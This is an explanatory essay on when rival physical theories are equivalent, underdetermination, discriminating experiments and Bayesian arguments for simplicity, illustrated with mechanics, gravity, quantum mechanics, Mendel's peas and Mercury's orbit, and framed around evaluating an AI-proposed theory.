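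### Which form of mechanics has less structure?

The spring from earlier shows how a translation works in practice. Its Lagrangian is L = ½v² − ½x², where x is position and v is velocity. The Legendre transformation turns this into a Hamiltonian in three steps:

1. Define the momentum p as the rate at which L changes with v. Here p = v.
2. Calculate pv − L, which is v² − ½v² + ½x², or ½v² + ½x².
3. Replace v with p. The result is the Hamiltonian, H = ½p² + ½x².

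A similar calculation recovers the Lagrangian from the Hamiltonian H. The velocity v is the rate at which H changes with the momentum p. Here that rate is p, so v = p, and pv − H gives the original Lagrangian.

This works only if each velocity corresponds to exactly one momentum and vice versa. If L is 3v, the momentum is 3 at every speed, so it doesn't determine the velocity. This Lagrangian is useless anyway, because its equation of motion is 0 = 0. *Hamiltonian Privilege* (Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A particle of light always travels at the speed of light c, whatever its momentum. If it moves to the right, its Hamiltonian is cp and its velocity is c, so the Lagrangian pv − H is pc − cp = 0, which no longer contains the momentum.

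Even where the translation works, philosophers dispute whether the two forms are one theory. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that they are not, because their spaces of possible states differ in structure. Barrett (2013), in *On the Structure of Classical Mechanics*, sets out her reasoning. The kinetic energy in a Lagrangian depends on the length of the velocity arrow, so the theory needs a notion of distance. The Hamiltonian form needs only something like area or volume, in a space whose points are combinations of position and momentum. Distances determine areas but not the reverse, since a 1 by 4 rectangle has the same area as a 2 by 2 one. North concludes that the Hamiltonian form has less structure and describes a classical world more accurately.

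Barrett replies that Lagrangians do not have to contain the usual kinetic energy term, since the theory also allows terms such as v⁴. When a Lagrangian does contain that term, the matching Hamiltonian contains ½p², which needs a length for momentum in the same way. North also measured structure by which changes of variables leave a theory's space of states intact. Swanson and Halvorson (2012), in *On North's "The Structure of Physics"*, object that she chose the wrong changes for both forms.

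Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, reaches the opposite conclusion to North's. In every classical system, velocity is the rate of change of position. The Lagrangian form has this built in, but the Hamiltonian form does not even distinguish position from momentum. For the spring, one can call p the "position" and −x the "momentum", and Hamilton's equations keep the same form. Curiel thinks this freedom misrepresents the physics, since a ruler measures x but not p. Hunt and colleagues see the same freedom as an advantage. They favour the Hamiltonian form because it requires fewer physical conditions and so covers more systems, including the particle of light.

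Barrett's later paper explains how such different verdicts are possible. If the Hamiltonian form keeps position distinct from momentum, it is categorically equivalent to the Lagrangian form wherever the Legendre transformation works. If it allows the two to be mixed, the equivalence fails. The equivalence also fails for physicists who care only about how a system's state changes and treat the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian as calculating devices. For example, doubling the spring's Lagrangian leaves the acceleration at −x, so the two cases are the same in the Lagrangian form. But the momentum changes from v to 2v, so the mass traces an ellipse instead of a circle on a graph of momentum against position, and the two cases differ in the Hamiltonian form. Anyone asking whether the two theories are equivalent therefore has to say which Hamiltonian mechanics they mean. An AI system that wrote down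 equations without saying which of their features matter would leave the same question open.

### Gravity as a force or as curved spacetime

In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that pulls bodies away from the straight, steady motion they would otherwise have. It pulls them towards places where the gravitational potential, a quantity with a value at every point in space, is lower. In the 1920s, Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote the theory without a gravitational force. In their version, called Newton–Cartan gravity, matter curves spacetime, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths available. Falling bodies can approach each other without a force pulling them together, much as two people who walk due north from different points on the equator get closer although neither of them turns. Both theories predict the same motions for any arrangement of matter, but spacetime is flat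 in Newton's theory and curved in Newton–Cartan gravity.

Anyone who starts with the force can calculate the one curved spacetime that matches it, but starting with the spacetime gives many possible forces. Suppose one ball falls above the north pole and another above the south pole. The table lists their accelerations in metres per second squared, with northward as positive. In the right-hand column, the potential has an extra term that adds a northward acceleration of 3 to everything.

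| | Ordinary potential | With the extra pull |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0 | 3 |
| Ball above the north pole | −9.8 | −6.8 |
| Ball above the south pole | 9.8 | 12.8 |

In both columns, each ball accelerates towards the ground at 9.8 m/s², and the balls accelerate towards each other at 19.6 m/s². No instrument could detect the extra pull, because the instrument would accelerate too. Physicists can therefore add any uniform acceleration to everything in the universe if they adjust the potential to match. The curved theory has only the combined effect of the potential and the standard of unaccelerated motion, which is the same for both columns. No uniform pull can remove the 19.6 m/s², and in the curved theory, it is a sign of curvature.

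Whether the theories are equivalent depends on whether the two columns describe different situations. Physicists traditionally assumed that they do. If so, Newton's theory makes a distinction that the curved theory cannot express, and Weatherall shows that the theories fail both Glymour's standard and the categorical one. He also proves that the theories are categorically equivalent if the columns describe the same situation. They still fail Glymour's standard in that case, because the curved theory does not single out one potential. Weatherall takes this as a sign that Glymour's standard is too strict. Electromagnetism can also be written with or without potentials, and many potentials correspond to the same field, yet physicists regard both versions as one theory.

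A puzzle about infinite space gives a reason to count the columns as the same. According to *Classical General Relativity*, Newton's theory appears to break down if matter fills an infinite universe evenly. Its equations allow everything to fall towards any point chosen as the centre, and nothing about the matter favours one point over another. At any moment, the forces for two choices of centre differ only by a uniform pull. If a uniform pull makes no physical difference, neither does the choice of centre, and the puzzle disappears.

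Some philosophers would answer that spacetime is either curved or not, so theories that disagree about it cannot be the same. Weatherall considers this view defensible but disagrees, because he thinks physicists learn which distinctions make sense by studying their best theories rather than deciding beforehand. He does not extend his conclusion to general relativity, which probably has no flat-spacetime version that is equivalent in this way.

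### Matrices and waves

Quantum mechanics began as two theories. In 1925, Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Paul Dirac developed matrix mechanics, which represents each measurable quantity as an infinite table of numbers, with rules for multiplying the tables together. In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics, which derives an atom's energies from standing waves, much as the length of a guitar string determines its notes. Schrödinger wrote that matrix mechanics "repelled" him, and Heisenberg said Schrödinger's remarks about picturing atoms were "crap".

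Schrödinger nevertheless found a way to turn waves into matrices. In the quantum version of the spring, for example, the standing waves have energies of ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, in convenient units. To build the matrix for position, one multiplies any two of these waves together, multiplies the result by the position x, and adds this up over all positions. The total is the entry in the row for one wave and the column for the other. The entries for neighbouring waves are 0.71, 1.00, 1.22 and so on, and all the others are zero. Heisenberg's rules give the same matrix.

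Schrödinger submitted his argument in mid-March 1926. Bolles (2004), in *Einstein Defiant*, notes that Carl Eckart sent off a similar one at the end of the month and Wolfgang Pauli outlined another in an April letter. Physicists soon treated the theories as one. But Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics-Part I*, argues that these proofs had gaps, and that no proof could have succeeded in 1926 because the theories were not yet equivalent, mathematically or in their predictions. He dates the real equivalence to 1932, when John von Neumann completed a more general theory. In it, the state of a system is an arrow in an abstract space with infinitely many dimensions. Matrices and waves are two ways of describing such arrows with numbers, much as one arrow on paper has different coordinates along different axes.

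Hanson (1961), in *Are wave mechanics and matrix mechanics equivalent theories?*, had already objected that the 1926 proofs matched two methods of calculation, not two physical theories. Schrödinger had thought of his waves as vibrating charged matter, which had no counterpart in matrix mechanics. Other historians defend Schrödinger, arguing that he never aimed to prove a full mathematical equivalence.

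If Muller is right, the physicists of 1926 merged two different theories. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think this was still a good decision, because it was fruitful and the theories' successors turned out to be the same theory. Similarly, an AI's theory and the accepted one might be different as they stand but become the same theory after small repairs to each.

### Searching for a translation

Anyone judging an AI's theory should therefore look for a translation before asking which theory is true. Glymour's standard requires defining every term of each theory in the language of the other, proving that each theory's laws follow from the other's under these definitions, and showing that translating a statement into the other theory and back gives a statement equivalent to the original. AI systems could do much of this work. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal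 proof, could then confirm the result even if no person could follow the proof. But it could not establish whether the formal statements capture what physicists mean, or whether a uniform pull on the whole universe makes a physical difference. People have to decide such questions before they know which statements need to be proved.

Norton's argument is weaker when a machine finds the proof that two theories make the same predictions. He could infer similar structure from such a proof because it was short enough for a journal article. An AI system might produce a million-line proof that two theories agree on every observation, and their structures might then have little in common. Such a pair would be closer to the deep underdetermination Quine had in mind than any of the standard examples from physics.

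No general method can determine whether a translation exists, at least for theories in standard formal logic. A self-contradictory theory translates only into other self-contradictory theories, so a method that could always tell whether two theories were intertranslatable could also be used to detect every self-contradictory theory. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. If both theories have finite lists of axioms, a computer could try every possible set of definitions and proof, and it would eventually find any translation that existed. But the search might take longer than the age of the universe, and it would never end if there was no translation.

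Failing to find a translation is thus poor evidence that two theories really differ. On Muller's account, some of the world's best physicists and mathematicians needed six years to get from Schrödinger's argument to a full equivalence. To show that no translation exists, someone has to find a feature that any translation would preserve and that only one of the theories has. The two theories of the hidden switches differ in such a feature. The single statement that switch 1 is on settles the position of every switch in the theory with the law, but no finite statement does so in the theory without it.

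## Can further evidence separate the AI's theory from the accepted one?

If the AI's theory and the accepted one really are different, a new observation may still decide between them. Scientists gathered the existing evidence before the AI's theory existed, so nobody chose it to tell the two apart. The theories might agree only under the conditions tested so far, like the two pendulum laws, whose predictions differ for wider swings.

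### Why a tie may not last

Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, argue that nobody can safely declare two theories empirically equivalent. They start from three premises:

1. What counts as observable changes, because new instruments detect things that were once purely theoretical.
2. A theory usually needs auxiliary assumptions before it yields predictions.
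3. Those assumptions change too. Scientists abandon some and acquire others.

A theory's list of observable consequences therefore grows and shrinks as the rest of science changes. Two theories whose lists match today may not match in fifty years, so they are tied only relative to what people know at the time.

An old dispute in astronomy illustrates all three premises. In Tycho Brahe's system of the 1580s, the planets circle the sun and the sun circles a motionless earth. It gives the same planetary positions as Copernicus's system. But if the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Tycho found no shift and counted this against Copernicus. The predicted size of the shift depends on an auxiliary assumption about how far away the stars are, and they are much further away than Tycho was willing to believe. In 1838, Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about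 0.3 arcseconds for one star, roughly 200 times too small for Tycho's instruments to detect.

Laudan and Leplin also discuss a harder case, which van Fraassen made famous. Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity. They imagine physicists discovering a new particle, the "bason", which only absolute motion produces. Counting basons would then measure the drift. If no basons turned up, a believer in the drift could reply that they appear only above some speed that the universe does not reach. If some did turn up, a believer in rest could say that they arise spontaneously, but could not explain how often. Laudan and Leplin admit that such replies can make the two views fit the evidence equally well again. They claim only that this equivalence depends on Newton's mechanics being right about motion, which can itself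 be tested.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first, which Samir Okasha discussed in 2002, is to compare entire systems of belief instead of single theories. If each system includes every auxiliary assumption its supporters need, no assumptions are left outside it to change. The second is that the rival need not be the same theory each time. Even if every tie eventually breaks, scientists will always face some tie if a new rival is always available.

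Okasha's packages are hard to apply to real cases, since nobody has written down a complete system of the world. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, considers such examples harmless. An AI's theory of gravity, for example, would probably share most of its auxiliary assumptions with accepted physics, including those about clocks and telescopes, so Laudan and Leplin's argument would apply to it. The reply about new rivals is more troubling here, because an AI might produce theories that fit the evidence equally well faster than laboratories could rule them out.

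Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, think Laudan and Leplin's reasoning is essentially correct but proves less than they claim. It shows that science has tools that may eventually end a tie. That seems right, since the three premises don't guarantee that the change, when it comes, will separate the two theories.

### Evidence that neither theory predicts

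In their second argument, Laudan and Leplin grant that two theories have the same observable consequences but deny that they must be equally well supported. Their main example is continental drift. If the continents have moved, every region's climate must have changed over time, and the magnetism of old rocks should point in a different direction from that of young rocks nearby. In the 1950s and 1960s, geologists found strong evidence of the magnetic change. By supporting continental drift, this evidence also supported the claim that climates have changed, even though that claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism.

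If a rival to the climate claim had exactly the same observable consequences but no connection to continental drift, the magnetic rocks would support the original claim but not the rival. An AI's theory and the accepted one could differ in the same way if only one of them followed from a broader theory with its own evidence.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the odds cannot change if both theories give every observation the same probability. Laudan and Leplin's empirically equivalent theories need only logically imply the same observations, so they can still give different probabilities to something that neither implies. In another of their examples, someone suspects that a coin is biased and then learns that a habitual drunk cut the die for it. The news makes the suspicion more credible, even though the suspicion implied nothing about the die-maker.

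However, support can't always pass up to a broader theory and down again to its other consequences. If a true consequence always supported the theory that implies it, and support for a theory always extended to everything else it implies, a black crow would be evidence that the moon is made of cheese, because "this crow is black" follows from "this crow is black and the moon is made of cheese". Laudan and Leplin avoid this result by denying that every true consequence is evidence. They imagine a preacher who claims that reading scripture brings on puberty, and who has 1,000 boys read it from the age of seven. Nine years later, all of them have reached puberty. His hypothesis implies this result, but the result does not support it, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway. Laudan and Leplin offer no general rule for when a true consequence counts as evidence, so scientists would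 still have to judge whether the broader theory is a real theory or just two claims joined by "and".

Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, concludes that indirect evidence of this kind favours Einstein's theory over Lorentz's, whereas virtues such as simplicity cannot settle the choice objectively. Sarkar (2000), in *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, criticises a later book in which Leplin relied on confirming auxiliary assumptions independently. Sarkar objects that Leplin wants to use only the auxiliary assumptions that fit well with theories already confirmed. A similar bias could affect the treatment of an AI's theory. Scientists have had decades or centuries to connect the accepted theory to the rest of science, so indirect evidence will tend to favour it until somebody works out what the AI's theory connects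 to.

### Rivals made by formula

Some philosophers have given recipes for making rivals to any theory, to try to show that every theory has rivals that no test can eliminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several that André Kukla proposed in 1996. For any theory T, one rival is that T is false but all its observable consequences are true. Another is that the world follows T whenever anyone is observing and some other law when nobody is. A third is that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make T look true. An AI system could produce thousands of these in a minute, so it matters whether they deserve attention.

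Kukla defends algorithmic rivals on the grounds that they are true or false like any other theory and fit the evidence perfectly. Dudău replies in *Algorithmic rivals* that they violate a proper conception of physical causation and are parasitic on the theories that generate them. The second charge is easy to check, because predicting where a planet will be tomorrow from "the world follows T when observed" requires doing the calculation with T. The rival has no way of its own to predict anything, and it doesn't explain why T works so well if T is false.

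Laudan and Leplin make a related objection to deleting everything unobservable from a theory and keeping the predictions. The result follows from the original theory, so anyone who accepts the original accepts it too. It is a more cautious version of the theory and does not compete with it. Kukla's first rival avoids this objection because it adds that T is false. The philosopher Kyle Stanford adds that the powerful beings are a version of Descartes' evil demon. The possibility of such beings is as much a reason to doubt that there is a table in the room as to doubt that there are electrons, so it raises no special problem for science.

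This gives scientists a way to recognise the manufactured rivals and a reason to ignore them, though it doesn't prove them false. If people can derive the AI's predictions only by first using the accepted theory's equations, the AI has probably restated the accepted theory and added a claim that it is false. A theory that yields the same predictions from its own laws deserves serious consideration.

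A new measurement can refute rivals that fit only the existing data, like the pendulum laws with extra terms that vanish at every measured angle. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, accepts that one can always construct such a rival but sees no reason to regard it as equally well supported.

### More data of the same kind

How long the two theories stay tied depends on what kind of data scientists collect next. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that more of the same data often cannot help. Scientists rarely observe the process they care about, so they observe proxies, which are measurable things associated with it, such as symptoms in place of an infection. A mechanism includes both the hidden process and the way it produces the measurements. For any body of proxy data,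 there is a set of mechanisms that would produce exactly that pattern. A question about the mechanism has a definite answer only if the answer is the same for every mechanism in the set.

In the nineteenth century, many doctors believed that bad air, or miasma, caused epidemics. Disease was more common near swamps, sewers and rotting waste, and the sanitary reforms the theory inspired often improved health. But germs also thrive in dirty water and crowded housing, so both theories could explain the pattern, and recording more smells and deaths would not have shown which was right.

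Scientists needed situations in which exposure to germs varied independently of the air. In 1855, John Snow compared London households in the same streets, which breathed the same air but bought water from different companies. The company that drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames had 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses, and the company with a cleaner source had 37. A believer in miasma could still have blamed vapours from the dirty water. Researchers made the case for specific germs only later, by isolating particular microbes and infecting animals with them.

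McCormick proves a limit on what anyone can conclude without such contrasts. Suppose two mechanisms produce identical data but imply different answers to a question, A and B. Any method that answers from the data will give answer A equally often whichever mechanism is real. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time when A is correct and 70% of the time when B is correct. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or higher.

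The limit does not depend on the amount of data, so even a billion more observations of the same kind would not change it. The same reasoning gives a limit of 90% if ten mechanisms survive and each implies a different answer. These limits are for the worst case, and a person with good reason to think A more probable can do better than half on average. McCormick accepts that simplicity might be such a reason, but wants researchers to declare it as an assumption and name the alternatives it excludes.

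The limit also applies only to questions whose answers depend on which surviving mechanism is true. Believers in either miasma or germs could recommend better sewers. People could similarly rely on any prediction that the AI's theory and the accepted one share, without knowing which theory was true.

According to McCormick, language models add a further danger because they tend to turn a set of surviving explanations into one fluent story, which he calls narrative collapse. Listing several factors avoids this only if the list shows which explanations contradict each other and what evidence would separate them. McCormick has not measured how often narrative collapse happens, and he expects the rate to vary with the model and the prompt. The experiments with simulated worlds had mixed results. GPT-5.5 seemed to commit to one explanation early, but GPT-6 Astra tested two explanations against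 each other.

He proposes three standards for anyone who presents an AI's output as the discovery of a mechanism:

- A "mechanism card" states what the explanation assumes about the hidden process and about the measurements, and what these assumptions establish. It must name at least one result that would refute the explanation.
- If several mechanisms survive, the researchers report all of them, or the range of answers they give, and mark the conclusions on which they agree.
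- The researchers evaluate the explanation with tests on which rival mechanisms would give different results, as well as on how well it predicts more of the same data.

### Peas and coin flips

McCormick illustrates the argument with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants from a line with round yellow seeds and a line with wrinkled green ones. All the offspring were round and yellow. When he bred these offspring with each other, the next generation had round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1.

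In Mendel's theory, each plant carries two copies of a factor for shape and two of a factor for colour, and passes on one of each at random. Round and yellow are dominant, so one copy is enough to produce them. The first-generation plants are double hybrids, with one copy of each version of both factors. When two of them breed, a seed has a 3/4 chance of being round and, independently, a 3/4 chance of being yellow. The expected proportions are therefore 9/16 round yellow, 3/16 round green, 3/16 wrinkled yellow and 1/16 wrinkled green.

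In the rival theory, a seed's traits don't depend on its parents. They are decided by two weighted coins, one that makes the seed round and one that makes it yellow, each with probability 3/4. This also gives a 9:3:3:1 ratio. Among 6,000 second-generation seeds, both theories predict 3,375 round yellow, 1,125 round green, 1,125 wrinkled yellow and 375 wrinkled green. Their predictions would still match for 6 million seeds.

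The two theories predict different results when a double hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant. The wrinkled green plant has no dominant copies to pass on, so the hybrid's contribution alone determines how each seed looks. In 1,200 seeds, Mendel's theory predicts 300 of each of the four types, while the coins still give 675, 225, 225 and 75.

A breeder would not have taken the coin theory seriously, because it predicts that about a quarter of the first generation would be wrinkled, and none was. The theories tied only because McCormick's comparison used just the pooled counts from the second generation. Scientists may unknowingly leave out similar evidence when they give an AI system a large table of results with no record of how each was produced.

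McCormick also trained small neural networks to predict seeds from the appearance of the parents. He gave some only the pooled second generation and others seeds from four kinds of cross, 1,200 from each, labelled by type. He had 60 networks in each group predict what a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one would produce, in a case where the correct answer was 25% of each type. To measure disagreement, he added up how far each network's four probabilities were from the group's average, then averaged the totals across networks. Among the networks that had predicted held-out seeds almost as well as the best in their group, disagreement fell from 0.095 without the extra crosses to 0.029 with them. Networks trained without the extra crosses gave round yellow an average probability of nearly half, while the others came within a percentage point of the right answer for every type.

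The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the second group had trained on seeds from the cross in question. It shows that the right data can settle what the pooled counts could not, but the networks could improve without discovering anything about inheritance.

### Choosing the test

A discriminating test is one for which the rivals predict different results. When several are available, scientists can compare them by expected information, the amount by which a test should reduce their uncertainty on average. If one theory has probability p and its only rival has 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

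−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty about which of the two theories is right is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when one theory is certain. A test's expected information is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty that would remain after it. To find that average, one uses Bayes' rule to calculate the uncertainty remaining after each possible result, then weights each amount by the probability of that result.

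Suppose Mendel's theory and the coins start at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and someone crosses two wrinkled green plants and looks at one seed. The probability that the seed is wrinkled and green is 1 under Mendel's theory and only 1/16 under the coins, so the overall probability is their average, 17/32. If the seed is wrinkled and green, the odds become 16 to 1 for Mendel and 0.32 bits of uncertainty remain. Any other seed refutes Mendel's theory and leaves no uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 17/32 × 0.32, or about 0.17 bits, so the expected information is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 bits.

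| Cross | Mendel's prediction | Coins' prediction | Expected information from one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two double hybrids | 9:3:3:1 | 9:3:3:1 | 0 bits |
| Double hybrid and wrinkled green | 1:1:1:1 | 9:3:3:1 | 0.09 bits |
| Two wrinkled green plants | All wrinkled green | 9:3:3:1 | 0.83 bits |

The cross McCormick uses, between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant, is good enough to separate these two theories, though it is far from the most informative. If Mendel is right, about 24 seeds will typically raise the odds in favor of his theory from even to 1,000 to 1.

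The ranking of tests depends on which rival theories are compared. Suppose a supporter of the coin theory patches it by adding that two wrinkled green plants always have wrinkled green offspring. The patched theory agrees with Mendel's about the third cross, so that test would now provide no information, down from 0.83 bits. The second cross still separates the two theories. No calculation can include a rival that nobody has thought of, and a test that would decide between two known theories may be useless against a third.

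When nobody knows where two theories diverge, a sensible place to look is where quantities that have always varied together can be separated, as Snow did with air and water. McCormick tried this on 22 models of three types, all trained on the same artificial data, in which two inputs were almost equal in every example. The models predicted new examples of the same kind about equally well, but when he changed one of the two inputs and held the other fixed, their predictions differed widely.

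AI systems can sometimes choose such tests themselves. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, Astra's collision between two red balls provided one full bit of information, because one explanation implied that the balls would stay red and the other that they would turn blue. Repeating the earlier collision between a red ball and a blue one would have provided no information.

AutoDiscovery, a 2025 system by Agarwal and colleagues, guides its search for hypotheses with Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much a result changes beliefs. McCormick points out that even a well-guided search has to keep track of the explanations that fit equally well, or find data that separate them. For example, a system could make many surprising discoveries in a hospital's records, yet the same two explanations could still fit every one of them.

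### Ties that no test can break

If two theories give the same probability to every result of every possible experiment, no experiment can be expected to provide information about which one is true. This applies to Kukla's manufactured rivals, and also to Newton's universe at rest and his universe in uniform motion, unless something like the bason (a hypothetical particle that would reveal absolute motion) exists.

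McCormick describes another way to construct such ties, by replacing a hidden quantity in a theory with its logarithm and adjusting the rule that connects it to the measurements. The two versions predict the same data, but they differ on whether the quantity's effects add up and on how large an intervention on it would be. More data from the old instruments could not separate them, though a new instrument that measured the hidden quantity more directly might.

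The philosopher John Earman found a more worrying example in general relativity. Einstein's equations allow universes that have different overall shapes but look the same to anyone inside them. Light from the regions that would reveal the difference never arrives, so even an observer who lived forever could not tell which universe she was in. These are serious cosmological models, whereas Kukla's rivals were invented to make a philosophical point. Laudan and Leplin's caution still applies, since the claim that no signal can ever arrive rests on general relativity, and a later theory might allow one.

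## Is the simpler theory more likely to be true?

When no test has separated two theories, scientists often choose the simpler one, a habit that philosophers call Ockham's razor. This choice can be practical, since a simple theory is usually easier to work with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates this practical claim from the claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true, which is much harder to defend. Whether the simpler theory is more likely to be true also depends on what "simple" means.

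### Kinds, parameters and length

A theory may be simpler than its rival because it posits fewer kinds of thing, has fewer free parameters, or takes less space to state. Philosophers call a theory parsimonious if it posits few kinds of thing, and elegant if its basic principles are few and concise. Free parameters are numbers that the theory doesn't specify, so people set them by fitting the data. The Standard Model of particle physics has about 19, not counting neutrino masses.

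These measures of simplicity often conflict. Astronomers explained the orbit of Uranus by positing another planet, Neptune, without complicating Newton's laws. To explain Mercury's orbit, the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested in 1895 that the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law might differ slightly from 2. This added a free parameter but no new object.

Each measure also has its own problems. Comparing kinds is straightforward only when one theory contains everything in the other plus something extra. An AI's theory would more likely drop some of the accepted theory's entities and add others. People also have to decide what counts as a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a new particle made of known constituents is a new kind of thing, and there is no obvious answer.

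Counting parameters can mislead too. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and it can't pass through three points unless they happen to line up. The curve y = sin(bx) has only one, but with a suitably large b it passes close to almost any finite set of points with heights between −1 and 1. The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in, which is a serious difficulty when an AI has invented its own concepts.

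### Why a sharp prediction counts for more

When two theories have equal likelihoods, only a higher prior probability can make the simpler one more probable under Bayes' rule. But when scientists say that two theories fit equally well, they often mean only that the theories do so with their free parameters set to the best-fitting values. In that case, the evidence may still favour one theory.

Textbooks such as Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* present this question as a dispute between Dr. A and Prof. B, whose theory, unlike Dr. A's, has an adjustable parameter. Suppose Dr. A's theory predicts that a quantity is exactly 50 units, while Prof. B's allows any value from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Scientists measure the quantity with an instrument whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and they get 50.

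1. On Dr. A's theory, the result is at the peak of the bell curve, where the probability is about 0.40 per unit.
2. If Prof. B sets his parameter to 50, his theory also gives 0.40 per unit. The theories are tied at best fit.
3. But his theory did not say that the value would be 50. If the true value were 20 or 90, a reading of 50 would be almost impossible. Averaged over all the values from 0 to 100, the probability is only about 0.01 per unit.
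4. The evidence therefore favours Dr. A by 0.40 ÷ 0.01, or about 40 to 1.

The average in the third step is the marginal likelihood. Prof. B's theory has a low one because it spreads its probability over many results that did not occur. Dr. A's theory does badly if the result is far enough from 50:

| Distance of the result from 50 | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 0 units | Dr. A, by 40 to 1 |
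| 1 unit | Dr. A, by 24 to 1 |
| 2 units | Dr. A, by 5 to 1 |
| 3 units | Prof. B, by 2 to 1 |

The odds also depend on the range that Prof. B's theory allows. For an exact match, they would be 400 to 1 with a range of 1,000 units, but only 4 to 1 with a range of 10 units. Someone has to choose the range without looking at the result, and people may disagree about what it should be.

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, applied this reasoning to Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves forward slightly on each orbit, and the pull of the other planets did not account for all of the movement. In 1921 the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, who rejected relativity, put the unexplained part at 41.6 arcseconds per century, with a standard deviation of about 2. Einstein's theory predicts 42.9, with nothing to adjust. Rival explanations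 added something adjustable to Newton's theory, such as the mass and orbit of the hypothetical planet Vulcan, a ring of matter around the sun, or Newcomb's change to the law of gravity.

Jefferys and Berger treated these rivals as a single "fudged" Newtonian theory. They reasoned that, before seeing the measurement, a believer in Newton would have thought a small discrepancy more likely than a large one, and either direction equally likely. A discrepancy of 100 arcseconds would have been accompanied by visible effects on Venus, Earth and Mars. They therefore used a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds, to represent these expectations. The probability density of Poor's result was 0.16 per arcsecond on Einstein's theory and 0.0056 on the fudged one, a ratio of 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein's.

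The figure of 50 is arbitrary, so they tried every other width. The ratio never fell below 27.7. They then replaced the normal curve with any distribution that was symmetric around zero and declined on both sides. The ratio still favored Einstein's theory by at least 15 to 1. A Newtonian could have avoided this result only by expecting a discrepancy near 42 from the start, and nothing except the measurement suggested that number.

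The calculation here favors the theory that makes the sharper prediction. Jefferys and Berger call that theory simpler, but Einstein's equations take far more mathematics to state than Newton's law with an altered exponent. Measuring simplicity by length would therefore have led to the wrong theory of Mercury's orbit.

The physicist David MacKay rejected any arbitrary bias towards simple models in an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). In his view, people who do the Bayesian calculation honestly are already applying the razor, whether they like it or not. Applied to an AI's theory, the calculation takes into account how much each theory left open before anyone fitted it. If the AI's theory has 30 fitted constants and the accepted theory has 3, an equal fit will usually be evidence for the accepted theory. Someone has to check that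 the AI has not fitted a constant and then presented it as a consequence of its laws. If the two theories' marginal likelihoods are equal for every possible result, comparing them cannot help anyone choose between the theories.

### Priors for simple theories

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed in 1921 that laws with fewer adjustable parameters should have higher prior probabilities. Jefferys and Berger think this is a useful strategy but object that it seems to assume the preference for simplicity it was supposed to explain. Harold Jeffreys himself doubted that anyone would ever state the rule precisely enough to give exact priors to all laws.

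Probability theory partly supports the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true. One could describe a falling body with a law containing time squared, another containing time cubed, another containing time to the fourth power, and so on without end. The probabilities of competing laws can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of these laws can have a prior of 1% or more, and every law beyond some point in the list must have a lower one. But this doesn't determine how to rank the laws before that point, so someone could still consider the law with the seventeenth power the most probable.

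Even if each simple law is more probable than each complicated one, the truth can still be more likely to be complicated than simple. Suppose one short law has a prior probability of 5% and a thousand long ones share the other 95% equally. The short law is over 50 times more probable than any single rival, but it still has a 95% chance of being false. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) points out that the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their complexity, so giving every formula the same prior amounts to believing that the truth is complex.

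Some philosophers accept the preference for simpler theories as basic. Richard Swinburne wrote in 1997 that simplicity is evidence for truth and that this principle does not rest on a more basic one. Philosophers have also looked for a justification that could persuade doubters without assuming that the world is simple.

### Forecasts, changes of mind and background facts

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity helps people predict. All measurements contain random errors, and a law with many free parameters fits those errors too. In 1608 Galileo rolled a ball down a slope, let it fly off the end and recorded how far it travelled from different starting heights. Jefferys and Berger fitted two laws to seven of his measurements. A sixth-degree polynomial passes through every point exactly but gives absurd distances for greater heights. A quadratic equation misses the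 points slightly but gives sensible distances for those heights.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to correct for this kind of overfitting. His criterion gives each model a score, and lower is better:

score = 2 × (number of free parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood at best fit)

An extra parameter improves the Akaike information criterion only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than about 2.7. The stricter Bayesian information criterion, an approximation to the marginal likelihood, sets this threshold at the square root of the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the threshold is 10.

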